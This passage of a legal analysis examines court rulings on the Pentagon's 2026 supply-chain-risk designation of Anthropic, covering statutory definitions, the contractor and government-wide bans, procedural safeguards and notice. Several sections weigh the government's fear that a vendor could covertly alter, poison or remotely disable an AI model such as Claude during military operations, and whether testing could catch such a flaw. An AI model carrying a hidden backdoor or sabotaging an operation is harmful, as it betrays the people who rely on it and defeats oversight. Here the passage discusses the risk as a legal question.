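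She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. This is a serious textual problem as well as a practical one, because Congress defined something that might happen to a product, while the majority's reading can be satisfied by what the vendor and the buyer have both written down.

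Judge Henderson then considered the company that replaces Anthropic, which will have to accept the Secretary's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier that refuses could lose subcontracts with other companies that do military work, as well as the sale itself.

Judge Henderson found no statutory authority for the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question, Reason notes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly states that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition. She dissented because she thought Anthropic fell outside it.

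### Criticism of the majority's reading

Dictionaries do not settle the meaning of "manipulate". They usually give both the neutral sense that the majority chose and a second sense, to control or change something by artful or unfair means, as when a trader manipulates a share price. The nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" favor the second sense.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. He accepts that hearings and committee reports cannot decide a case by themselves, but observes that Supreme Court justices with varied outlooks have recently been willing to look beyond a law's text.

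The history is better evidence of what worried Congress than of what the words cover. Anyone arguing for a narrow reading also has to explain why the drafters replaced the older law's "subvert" with "manipulate".

Military usage may explain the new wording. The Pentagon's manual on cyberspace operations, issued six months before the Act became law, uses "deny" and "manipulate" for two effects of a cyberattack. An attacker denies a system by degrading, disrupting or destroying it. An attacker manipulates a system by changing it or its information, through techniques such as deception and spoofing. If the drafters borrowed these terms, they may have changed the verb to cover attacks that corrupt a system without visibly degrading it, while still having only attacks in mind. This is conjecture, but it would explain the change without making the statute cover every vendor that limits its product.

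*Fischer v. United States* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about the word "otherwise," also helps Anthropic. The case concerned a criminal law used against people who entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The law punishes anyone who destroys or conceals records to keep them out of an official proceeding, or who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" the proceeding. The court held, six to three, that the general words take their meaning from the specific ones before them, and so require some impairment of evidence or of other things used in the proceeding. Judge Katsas had read the law in much the same way when he dissented from the D.C. Circuit ruling that the Supreme Court later set aside.

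The comparison is imperfect. Courts have an extra reason to read a law narrowly when it can send people to prison, and the items in the obstruction law share an obvious subject, while sabotage and data extraction are more loosely connected. Still, Judge Henderson used the same method, and the government would have to explain why it should produce a different answer here.

The word "manipulate" appears again at the end of the definition, which creates a further problem. If it means to arrange or control skillfully in both places, the statute covers anyone who skillfully arranges a product's design to control its function, which fairly describes engineering. The majority relied on "deny", which is narrower, but the verbs in the statute are alternatives, so the Pentagon could rely on "manipulate" alone in another case. Some overlap is normal when a list ends in a general phrase, but it is less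 normal for that phrase to cover the whole industry the law regulates.

Most public criticism has been about the effect on contractors. CCIA argues that the ruling fails to distinguish "legitimate, transparent contractual licensing terms" from hostile conduct, and that it turns a protection against espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism". CCIA represents technology companies that want to set their own terms, but Judge Henderson, who has no such interest, made a similar point.

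Anthropic argued in its October 13 petition for rehearing by the full court that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government can reply that a customer who declines to use a product is not punishing anyone, and that the Secretary must still find an exclusion necessary. This reply is stronger for the Pentagon's own contracts than for subcontracts, where the excluded company loses a willing private customer.

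Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may also make companies more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. That would be unfortunate for a supply chain law, because the Pentagon is safer when its suppliers are candid about what their products will not do. A vendor that expects candor to count against it has some reason to describe its product's limits vaguely.

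### How far the rule reaches

Suppose a company makes a drone with software that prevents it from flying near airports, and explains this in the manual. The company has skillfully arranged the design to decline a use, which meets the majority's definition of manipulation. The drone could therefore become a supply chain risk if a new Secretary dislikes a limit that the Pentagon used to like. Under the narrower version of the holding, that would happen only if the Pentagon also believed its contract entitled it to fly the drone near airports. Under Judge Henderson's reading, it could not happen, because the company has deceived no one.

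Section 4713, on every reading, covers a vendor that hides a kill switch in its software so that it can disable the product during a conflict. Congress wrote the law for a case much like this one.

The case is harder if the vendor discloses the switch. Suppose a contract openly lets the vendor shut the software down remotely if the customer breaks the license. Judge Henderson's insistence on deception would seem to leave this vendor outside the definition, although disclosing the switch doesn't change the danger to an operation. The majority's approach is most appealing here because it considers what could happen to the system. The other side's answer is that the Pentagon can easily avoid a danger it knows about by refusing to buy the product and writing clauses that keep its contractors from using it.

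Other vendors limit use only through a license. A mapping program's license might forbid using it to plan airstrikes, even though the program has no way to detect that use. The vendor does "decline to allow" a use, which is how the majority defines "deny". But it has not changed the program's design, and it is hard to argue that a license controls how the program operates. The majority's emphasis on what Anthropic encodes in Claude suggests that a license alone would not count as manipulation.

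This conclusion may not protect the mapping company for long, because it could build the license terms into its next update. The majority reasoned similarly about Anthropic, whose two disputed restrictions are also written terms rather than part of the software. If a license term and the ability to issue updates are enough, very few software companies fall outside the definition. A later court could distinguish the mapping company on the grounds that Anthropic trains values into Claude and that AI models are difficult to inspect. Those facts make the prediction about Anthropic more reasonable, although neither is part of the definition.

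### Whether the wording of section 3252 explains the opposite results

Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252 because that section has a narrower definition. The text makes this distinction convincing. Both definitions contain the word "deny", but a refusal that Anthropic openly trained into Claude fits a neutral sense of "manipulate" much better than it fits "subvert". A judge could accept both courts' readings without contradiction.

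Whether the courts' views of the evidence are also consistent depends on how one reads the majority's holding. If limits that Anthropic discloses are enough to count as manipulation, the majority did not need to ask whether the company might act in secret, and Judge Lin's findings on that subject do not matter. If the holding rests on a fear that Anthropic would build in limits contrary to the contract, the courts do conflict, because the majority found reasonable a fear much like the one for which Judge Lin saw no "articulable basis". The statutes' different wording also does not explain why one court saw a contract dispute in the executive's question and the other saw only a question.

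The distinction between the statutes lets the government keep its victory under section 4713 without proving bad faith, but the majority's "no quarrel" remark will help Anthropic defend the California judgment. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and adopts Judge Henderson's reading, the definition in section 4713 would be much closer to the one in section 3252. The Pentagon would then need evidence that Anthropic was likely to deceive it, which Judge Lin looked for in a very similar file and did not find.

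## The contractor ban and the government-wide ban

Sections 3252 and 4713 let officials act only on what the government buys, whatever the statutes mean by a supply chain risk. Two of the February 27 orders went well past that limit. The Hegseth Directive banned contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the Presidential Directive imposed a government-wide ban. Judge Lin ruled against both bans, but on the narrower question of authority, Anthropic won easily on the contractor ban and lost on the government-wide ban.

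### Why no statute supports the contractor ban

Both statutes limit the Secretary's power to procurements. A shipbuilder that uses Claude to answer emails from its private customers isn't selling Claude to the Pentagon, so there is no procurement to exclude Anthropic from. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nothing in section 3252 lets the Secretary make all defense contractors, including those that never work on a covered system, stop working with an excluded company. Section 4713 applies to far more products, but each of the four actions it allows is also a step in a government purchase.

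Judge Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott", a labor law term for pressuring a neutral company to stop dealing with someone else. Congress imposed a similar restriction by statute in Huawei's case, but it has not given the Secretary of Defense a general power to do the same to other suppliers.

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private buyer that may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. That freedom lets the Pentagon choose its suppliers, but not its suppliers' other business partners. Telling thousands of companies whom they may trade with in their private business is regulation, and an agency needs a statute for that. Harlow, the government's lawyer, came close to agreeing at the July hearing. According to Parloff, he said that an across-the-board ban would look more like regulation, and that the Secretary has no legal authority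 beyond the covered procurement actions.

In its written argument, too, the government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. It never defended the ban on the merits, arguing instead that there was nothing for a court to strike down.

### The argument that the post had no legal effect

Eric Hamilton, speaking for the government at a hearing on March 24, said Hegseth's post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. On this view, the formal action was the designation that followed. Mongan, speaking for Anthropic, called this a significant concession but pointed out that it came 25 days after a post that more than 13 million people had read. He said an ordinary employee at a military contractor would read the post "to say exactly what it says".

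The government's argument has some logic, because an order that an official has no power to give binds nobody, and a contractor whose lawyers were confident of that could have ignored this one. But the government did not act as if the ban had no effect. At the same hearing, its lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against the ban and said that the Pentagon "will take action as needed". According to Parloff's notes, Harlow described the ban in July as no longer part of the case, and Mongan replied that the post was still up. Hegseth had not rescinded the ban when Judge Lin ruled in August.

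Judge Lin took a pragmatic view of finality, giving more weight to Hegseth's rank and the order's immediate effect than to its informal setting. She compared the post to an Environmental Protection Agency press release announcing that the agency would not consider certain pesticide studies on human subjects. The D.C. Circuit held in 2003 that the press release was a binding rule because companies could no longer rely on those studies.

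She also considered how the Pentagon might enforce the ban. Because the Supreme Court recognized the government's freedom to choose its contractors in *Lukens Steel*, the Pentagon could quietly stop giving contracts to a contractor that disobeyed, without suing, and the contractor might never learn why. This makes the ban risky to ignore, even though that freedom doesn't authorize it.

Her best point is that the government's argument is circular. If a court could not review an action that an agency lacked authority to take, it could never set aside an action for lack of authority, and the orders with the weakest legal basis would be the safest from review.

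Companies also appeared to take the government's words seriously. Several law firms told clients that military contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions as a whole. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model on work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

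TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April for four technology trade groups, lists questions that contractors still could not answer after the concession in March. One was whether a cloud platform that hosts Claude beside dozens of other models counts as a "partner" of the military, which would bar it from offering Claude even to customers with no government connection. By then the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) had forbidden the Pentagon to enforce the ban while the case continued, so the question never got an answer.

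### What the orders would forbid three contractors to do

Suppose three companies have Army contracts. One builds Claude into a command system. Another repairs trucks, and its staff use Claude under an ordinary business license to draft the progress reports its contract requires. The third makes boots and uses Claude only to run its online shop for hikers.

| Company's use of Claude | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 determination | Hegseth Directive |
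|---|---|---|---|
| Built into a command system | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Incidental use on an Army contract | Allowed | Forbidden, as the government reads it | Forbidden |
| Commercial business only | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The command system is a national security system, so either statute covers a model built into it. The Pentagon can tell the system's contractor to drop Anthropic as a subcontractor, and it has already done so under section 4713. After the March notice, the Pentagon canceled its own contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to the case history of the D.C. Circuit suit.

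The section 3252 entry in that row needs a qualification. In the California case, the Justice Department said the designation applies only where Anthropic is a formal subcontractor on a specific project, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A company that got Claude from a reseller might therefore argue that the designation does not apply to its use of Claude. The Pentagon could probably close that gap by stating in the contract what the system may contain.

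The truck company is safe under section 3252, because the Pentagon's rules exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract. The Justice Department went further than this case required, saying that a contractor could use Claude under a general license even to write software for a national security system. That is a surprising concession from a department worried about sabotage, since Claude's code would then end up inside the systems the designation is supposed to protect.

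In a passage quoted by TechNet, the government told the D.C. Circuit that its section 4713 determination keeps Anthropic's software from "being used in the performance of Department contracts". Drafting a report that a contract requires is part of performing that contract. TechNet reads the procurement rules the same way, and says its members now have to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" That can be hard for a software company to answer, because nobody may remember which lines of old code Claude helped write.

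In an early March memo, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, told officials to put the restriction into all current and future contracts. She gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied. She ruled out waivers and allowed temporary exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

It is less certain that the statute itself goes this far. Its power to exclude a named company from a contractor's work concerns subcontracts, and selling an ordinary software license may not make Anthropic a subcontractor. The D.C. Circuit majority, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, upheld the determination because of the risk from integrating Claude into "the Department's information systems, by the Department or its contractors". The truck company's office computers are not obviously among those systems. The company could make this argument, but it probably wouldn't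 risk an Army contract to keep using Claude.

Neither statute affects the bootmaker. The Justice Department accepted that Pentagon contractors may keep using Claude commercially and on work for other federal agencies. Only the Hegseth Directive would make the bootmaker stop using Claude in its online shop or lose its Army contract. Because the directive covers "any commercial activity", it applies to contractors' sales to Anthropic as well as their purchases from it, so a cloud company with a Pentagon contract could not rent servers to Anthropic.

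The directive also seems to contradict itself. It required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. But the Pentagon used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner companies, and the ban, read literally, required those companies to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately.

### Whether the president had the power to order a government-wide ban

Anthropic argued that the Presidential Directive was ultra vires because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave the president the power to issue it. The model for this kind of claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, found no such power in either, and upheld an injunction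 against the seizure. The steel companies had sued the Secretary of Commerce rather than Truman, and Anthropic likewise sued the agencies that carried out the directive but not the president.

Trump's post, like Truman's defense of the seizure, relies on no statute. But Truman took private property, while Trump told the government's own departments which software to stop using. The president supervises those departments and commands the military, and Harlow reminded Judge Lin in July that presidents have powers that a secretary does not. A president can easily justify telling agencies to stop using a product he considers unsafe, but a permanent ban on doing business with one company is harder to justify because Congress has passed detailed laws on how agencies must choose their suppliers.

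Anthropic could have relied heavily on those laws, but its brief cited only four, as examples, and mentioned Congress's "power of the purse". Judge Lin found this inadequate, partly because of *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). In that case, Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard by arguing that its closure violated the federal law on closing military bases. The Supreme Court held that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding his authority under a statute. Otherwise, every dispute over that authority would become a constitutional case.

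After *Dalton*, Anthropic could have claimed that the government had violated a particular procurement statute. Several states made such a claim against President Biden's minimum wage for federal contractors, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for them in 2024. Judge Lin cited their case and noted that Anthropic was not making that kind of claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that the president had clearly exceeded any "background constitutional authority" he has, and she held that a few passing references were not enough to show this.

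So the government won this count without Judge Lin deciding that a president may ban a company from federal business. Mongan had objected at the hearing that, on the government's view, nobody could get a court to review a directive that admittedly exercises no statutory power. *Dalton* doesn't entirely rule out his objection, because the Supreme Court distinguished *Youngstown* there on the ground that Truman had claimed no statutory authority, and the president claimed none in the Presidential Directive either. A fuller version of the argument might do better on appeal. Anthropic needs this argument less now, because Judge Lin held that the same directive was unconstitutional retaliation and that it denied the company due process.

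### Why only some agencies violated section 558(b)

Anthropic brought a claim under section 558(b), which bars unauthorized sanctions and orders, against the agencies that had followed the president's post. As of early April, Wiley Connect noted, the government had issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out the directive. Each agency improvised, and the claim's outcome varied with what each had done.

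The government called all of this "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models that was neither a sanction nor an order. Harlow added that several of the agencies had no contract with Anthropic and got Claude through a cloud company that offered many models. This would ordinarily be a strong argument, since an agency doesn't punish anyone by dropping one chatbot because its staff prefer another.

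Judge Lin replied that "context matters". Agencies had said they were cutting ties with Anthropic to carry out the president's directive, most of them within hours. Anthropic lost each agency as a customer and could not seek new business there. She treated these decisions as final orders with immediate legal effects.

She reasoned that the orders were not "authorized by law" because the directive behind them was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. She did not find that agencies lack the power to stop using software. Anthropic could therefore lose the ultra vires claim but win the section 558(b) claim over the same directive. If an appeals court reversed both constitutional rulings, however, her reasoning would no longer support the section 558(b) ruling against agencies that had relied only on the president's post. The Pentagon is in a different position because it relied on the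 Hegseth Directive and the section 3252 designation, which she also found unlawful on statutory grounds.

Besides the Pentagon, the agencies that lost were the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that his department was "terminating all use of Anthropic products", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to authorize Claude and declared its use "strictly prohibited".

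Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA won because the record did not show that they had finished deciding. Health and Human Services, for instance, said it "will be disabling" Claude and told employees to look for alternatives. Four other bodies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, won because Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence they had taken part.

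The difference between the two groups is not always clear. The Energy Department lost, although its nuclear security agency had told teams to "pause work" involving Anthropic's AI and had issued stop-work orders, which are normally temporary. Commerce won, although several of its offices had already removed Anthropic's products from their systems. Judge Lin explained the division in a couple of sentences with citations to the record, so an appeals court could well move an agency from one group to the other without changing the rest of her reasoning.

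### Ordinary ways to stop buying from a company

The California rulings do not require the government to buy Claude. Judge Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as Good Morning America (2026) quoted her. An agency can let a contract expire or choose a competitor for the next one. A standard clause on termination "for the convenience of the government" usually also lets it end a contract early without alleging fault, if it pays for the work already done and certain other costs. Harlow asked that any final order preserve the right to terminate without cause, and Judge Lin wrote in August that the relief she was granting would not stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic.

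The Justice Department said in the spring that the Pentagon could also bar contractors from using Claude, even as a coding tool, although it would have to use some means other than the section 3252 designation.

An agency that wants to keep a company out of federal contracting altogether has to use suspension or debarment. Debarment bars a company from new contracts throughout the executive branch, generally for no more than three years. The grounds include fraud, bribery, antitrust violations, serious failures to perform a contract, and any other cause serious enough to cast doubt on whether the company is a responsible contractor. The agency must tell the company its reasons and consider its response before deciding. Suspension temporarily excludes a company when there is already evidence of misconduct and the government needs protection during an investigation or legal proceeding. It can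 take effect immediately, and the company contests it afterward. The rules allow both measures only to protect the government, and TechNet's brief cites the provision that an agency may not debar a company "for purposes of punishment".

The Pentagon did not start either process against Anthropic and would have had trouble finding a ground for one. Refusing a contract term is not one of the listed grounds. The catch-all ground is broad, but it concerns a company's honesty and ability to perform, and Hegseth had praised Claude's abilities three days before he ordered the designation.

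The directives were harsher than debarment. The Presidential Directive has no end date, and it took effect without any of the steps that the debarment rules require. The Hegseth Directive also restricted sales to defense contractors for their private business, which even a company debarred for fraud may still make.

TechNet argues that the section 4713 determination was a "de facto debarment", meaning an exclusion with the effect of debarment but without the process. The government told the D.C. Circuit that it had not debarred Anthropic, because the determination only keeps the company's software out of Pentagon contracts. The government's argument is stronger. The determination does not stop other agencies from buying from Anthropic, and Congress created section 4713 as a separate power with its own procedure, so the Pentagon did not also have to follow the debarment rules. But this defense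 works only if the Pentagon followed the section 4713 procedure, which TechNet and Anthropic both deny.

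## The findings and reports required before a designation

Section 3252 protects a supplier by requiring officials to complete certain steps before the Secretary excludes it, but it does not let the supplier respond first. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these steps "institutional safeguards" and held that the Pentagon had failed to complete three of them.

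| Step | Required by | What the Pentagon's file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Statute | A statement that officials did so |
| Joint recommendation by the acquisition under secretary and the Chief Information Officer | Pentagon rule | A joint recommendation |
| Risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary | Pentagon rule | A four-page memo by the research under secretary |
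| Written findings on necessity and on less intrusive measures | Statute | Both findings, in the statute's own words, with no alternatives named |
| Notice to committees, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | Statute | Six identical letters without that discussion |

The first two steps raised few problems in court. The Pentagon's rule preserves an older requirement that the two officials find a "significant" risk, but in the sentence Judge Lin quoted from their joint recommendation, they wrote only "that there is supply chain risk" in using Anthropic. She did not rely on this difference.

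### The finding on less intrusive measures

Hegseth wrote in his determination, his letter to Anthropic and his letters to Congress that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available to reduce such supply chain risk". But there is no record in the file of any specific measure that anyone considered. Michael declared in court on March 17 that the Pentagon had considered "whether less restrictive means than exclusion and removal" could reduce the risk, but he did not name any.

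Judge Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without doing the analysis behind it. She cited a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision holding that an agency breaks the law when it gives "mere lip service" to a legal standard. That case was about the Navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales. Congress had told the agency that licensed the sonar use to keep harm to marine mammals as low as practicable, so that agency, like Hegseth, had to consider whether milder measures would be enough.

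The government's best reply is that section 3252 requires "a determination in writing" but does not say that the determination must contain reasons. Courts also normally presume that officials have done what they say they did. On this reading, Hegseth's one sentence was enough, because Congress required the discussion of alternatives in the notice to its committees instead. But the Pentagon did not discuss alternatives in that notice.

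### The letters to Congress

Hegseth sent the six letters when he made the designation. All six conclude that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but none describes a measure he considered.

This is the clearest of the three errors because a judge can find it by reading the letters. Secrecy doesn't excuse the error. The statute lets the Secretary withhold his reasons from the public in some cases but has no similar exception for the committees, and the government filed its whole record in open court without pointing to a fuller classified version.

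The notice also matters more since December 2024, when Congress kept it but cut most of the other steps. The committees are now the only people outside the Pentagon whom the Secretary must notify before he excludes a supplier. They can hold hearings, ask questions and change the law, but they cannot veto his decision. If the notice only repeats the statute, the committees have little to question him about.

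### Who wrote the risk assessment

Michael, not the intelligence under secretary, wrote the risk assessment, and he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. But the two officials who made the recommendation wrote that the Chief Information Officer had provided the analysis.

Michael explained the departure from the rule in his March 17 declaration. He wrote that his office had "assumed responsibility" for supply chain assessments relating to AI after several reorganizations in 2025 and because of its "institutional and subject matter expertise". This makes some sense, since an office that works on AI may know more about how a language model can go wrong than one that tracks foreign spies. But Judge Lin noted that Michael did not claim that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that the Pentagon had amended the rule.

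An agency generally has to follow its own regulations until it changes them, a principle that lawyers usually trace to a 1954 Supreme Court decision in an immigration case. The statute no longer requires the assessment, so the Pentagon could easily have changed this regulation. But it kept the requirement in the rules it reissued in July 2026, which does little to support the claim that the job had moved to Michael's office the year before.

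The government can point to an exception in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). The Supreme Court let a transport regulator overlook gaps in a trucking company's application because the rule on applications existed mainly to help the regulator, and the gaps had not substantially harmed the competitors who objected. The Pentagon's rule likewise exists partly to give the Secretary good advice, and he could decide whose advice he wanted.

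Michael had a stake in the talks as a negotiator, which weakens that argument. A negotiator is badly placed to judge whether a company is a stubborn supplier or a hostile one, particularly when his evidence is how it behaved in the negotiations. The intelligence under secretary had no such stake and would have been better able to say whether the government had any intelligence suggesting that Anthropic planned sabotage.

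### Harmless error

The government conceded at the March hearing that the Pentagon had made procedural errors. By the summer it was arguing that the errors were harmless. The APA requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", which means a judge should not cancel an agency's decision over an error that made no difference to it. A report that reached a committee a day late would probably be harmless in this sense.

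Judge Lin took her test for harmless error from a 2005 Ninth Circuit decision about logging in Alaska's Tongass National Forest. The Forest Service had misread an economic forecast and doubled the expected demand for timber. The Ninth Circuit held that a court can call an error harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the agency's procedure or on the substance of its decision. Judge Lin also cited a 2003 D.C. Circuit ruling that an "utter failure to comply" with a required procedure is not harmless "if there is any uncertainty at all" about its effect.

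Judge Lin held that the Pentagon's errors were not harmless by that standard, because the required steps were central to the designation and affected both how the Pentagon reached its decision and what it decided. She rejected two reasons for thinking the result would have been the same. The first was what the government's brief called Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action"; she answered that he might have changed his mind with more complete information. The second was that no committee had asked for more, which she said did not show what Congress would have done after a proper briefing.

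Her first answer may be generous to Hegseth, who had announced on February 27 that his decision was final. The government's argument is still hard to accept, because if a Secretary's refusal to reconsider made his errors harmless, the required steps would restrain only a Secretary who was still undecided.

The test Judge Lin used is easier to attack on appeal because it requires the agency to dispel nearly all doubt that its error was harmless. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court said that the party challenging an agency normally has to show that an error caused harm.

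Anthropic could probably meet the ordinary burden on the risk assessment. An official outside the talks might well have asked whether Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, a claim the government later backed away from. The burden is harder to meet for the letters, because better letters would not by themselves have stopped the designation. Anthropic has to argue that describing the alternatives would have required someone at the Pentagon to examine them.

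Procedural errors are also the easiest to fix. If an appeals court agreed with Judge Lin only about the missed steps, the Pentagon could order a new assessment, notify the committees again and issue much the same designation.

### What the Pentagon could have done instead

A less intrusive measure counts under section 3252 if it is reasonably available "to reduce" the risk, even if it would not eliminate it. The government can fairly reply that a measure that barely reduces the risk is no substitute for exclusion. The Pentagon had several less intrusive measures to consider.

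The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from someone else, which does not require "extraordinary powers", according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. This would have hurt the company far less. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic estimated that the government's combined measures, including the contractor ban, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

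As the government pointed out, ending the agreement would not have kept Anthropic out of military systems as a subcontractor. But the Pentagon can write restrictions into its contracts, and it can also review subcontractors itself. One procurement rule Anthropic cited to the D.C. Circuit lets a contracting officer decide directly whether a proposed subcontractor is fit for the work, instead of leaving that to the main contractor.

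The Pentagon could also have changed vendors in an orderly way, and it planned to do so. Its Chief Information Officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks", so officials evidently thought they could manage the risk for that long. The government could answer that it accepted the danger temporarily because removing Claude overnight would have been worse. But any precautions the Pentagon relied on during those months were less intrusive measures, and the file contains no explanation of why they could not continue.

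The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude, and this testing is the measure that most directly addresses the government's fear of a poisoned model. The government objected that AI models are too opaque to inspect fully, but Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's file about the existing tests or why they would fall short.

The Pentagon could also have kept using a version of Claude it had already tested. Its need for the newest models is a good reason not to stay on that version indefinitely, but a weaker reason not to use it during a transition.

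Finally, Hegseth could have limited his section 4713 determination to the uses of Claude where a hidden flaw would be most dangerous, such as weapons and command systems. A flaw in software that summarizes personnel policies would be much less dangerous. He instead made the determination as broad as the statute allows.

Some of the government's objections are substantial, and a short memo setting them out in early March might have satisfied Judge Lin on this point. But since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later, such as the subcontractor problem.

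### The same finding in the D.C. Circuit

Section 4713 requires the same finding in the same words. Anthropic argued to the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had not reasonably considered less intrusive measures, including narrower exclusions and controls on how the Pentagon operates Claude. It relied on two of that court's precedents. In *City of Brookings Municipal Telephone Co. v. FCC* (1987), the court faulted a regulator for failing to consider reasonable alternatives. In *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), it struck down a rule on truckers' working hours because the agency had not considered the effect on drivers' health, although Congress required it to.

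At the May argument, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that Hegseth was legally required to seek less intrusive measures, Bloomberg Government reported. Dunbar added that the designation, unlike a simple decision not to buy from the company, damages its reputation.

The D.C. Circuit majority listed the finding about less intrusive measures among the things an agency head must determine before acting. It denied Anthropic's petitions, concluding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution, and so rejected the argument about less intrusive measures along with the rest. Judge Henderson's dissent "focused entirely" on the definition of supply chain risk, according to CCIA. She thought Anthropic fell outside that definition, so she did not need to decide whether Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures.

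The panel had shown its reluctance to supervise such choices in April, when it refused to suspend the determination. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. A judge comes close to that kind of management by telling the Secretary that testing would have been enough, but not by asking only whether he considered testing, as Judge Lin did in her ruling on the finding.

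Anthropic won this point in one court and lost it in the other. The wording of the finding cannot explain the difference, but the definition of the risk may explain part of it. Judge Lin looked for protection against covert sabotage, and testing offers some. The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with limits that Anthropic openly trains into Claude. Testing can show an officer that Claude will refuse a task, but the officer still cannot use Claude for it. Under section 4713, the serious alternatives are therefore to stop buying the model and to keep contractors from using it.

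Those alternatives would do much of what the determination does. Anthropic can argue that the Pentagon could have protected its systems through ordinary contract terms, without declaring the company a national security risk. The government can reply that if ordinary terms would keep Claude out of the same contracts, an exclusion is not much more intrusive. The answer depends on how much business a company loses from customers who have no military contracts but leave because of the declaration. Congress did not say whether losing those customers makes a measure more "intrusive".

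## Notice and the chance to respond

Anthropic argued on two grounds that the Pentagon should have heard from it before excluding it. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and allow 30 days for a reply, and the Fifth Amendment guarantees due process whatever procedure a statute provides. Section 3252 gives suppliers no right to notice, so in the California case the company could rely only on the Constitution. It won in California but lost on both grounds in the D.C. Circuit.

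In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department had followed its statute but still violated due process when it designated an Iranian opposition group a foreign terrorist organization without first letting the group respond.

### What Anthropic received, and when

Anthropic knew from the February 24 meeting that Hegseth might designate it if it refused his terms. It did not see the Pentagon's reasons until after it sued.

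| Document | Date on it | When Anthropic received it |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth Directive | February 27 | February 27, as a public post on X |
| Section 3252 letter | March 3 | March 4 |
| Section 4713 notice | March 3 | March 4, by email |
| Section 3252 determination, with the Michael memo | March 3 (memo March 2) | After it sued on March 9 |
| Section 4713 determination | March 3 | March 19 |
| Refusal to reconsider the section 4713 determination | June 3 | By June 4 |

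Both documents that arrived on March 4 announced decisions Hegseth had already made. The section 3252 letter gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company learned the factual basis for that designation only through the lawsuit. If Anthropic had appealed in the first few days, it would have had to guess at the Pentagon's reasons.

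On the morning of March 4, Michael also emailed Amodei about the contract. He wrote that he had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers, and said, "I think we are very close here". He appears to have attached new contract language, and he added that he was running out of time.

### Whether the Pentagon had an urgent reason

The Pentagon skipped the 30 days by invoking section 4713's exception for an urgent national security interest.

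Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon's reasons for the exclusion came largely from Michael's memo. The emergency was therefore presumably the one he described, in which Anthropic stops or alters Claude during a military operation. The country was then in what the D.C. Circuit called "an active military conflict", and an official who believed Michael would not have wanted to spend a month exchanging letters with the company.

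Some emergencies justify acting without notice because a warning would let the target act first. For example, the Treasury can freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank accounts without notice because the group could otherwise move the money. That reasoning does not fit Anthropic well. Hegseth had warned the company in person three days before his deadline and then announced the designation publicly, so a letter asking for its response would not have alerted it to anything new.

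The six-month phase-out is harder to reconcile with urgency. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", but gave them until early September. If the Pentagon had sent an ordinary notice on March 3, the 30 days would have ended in early April. Hegseth could have read Anthropic's reply and still had five months of the phase-out left.

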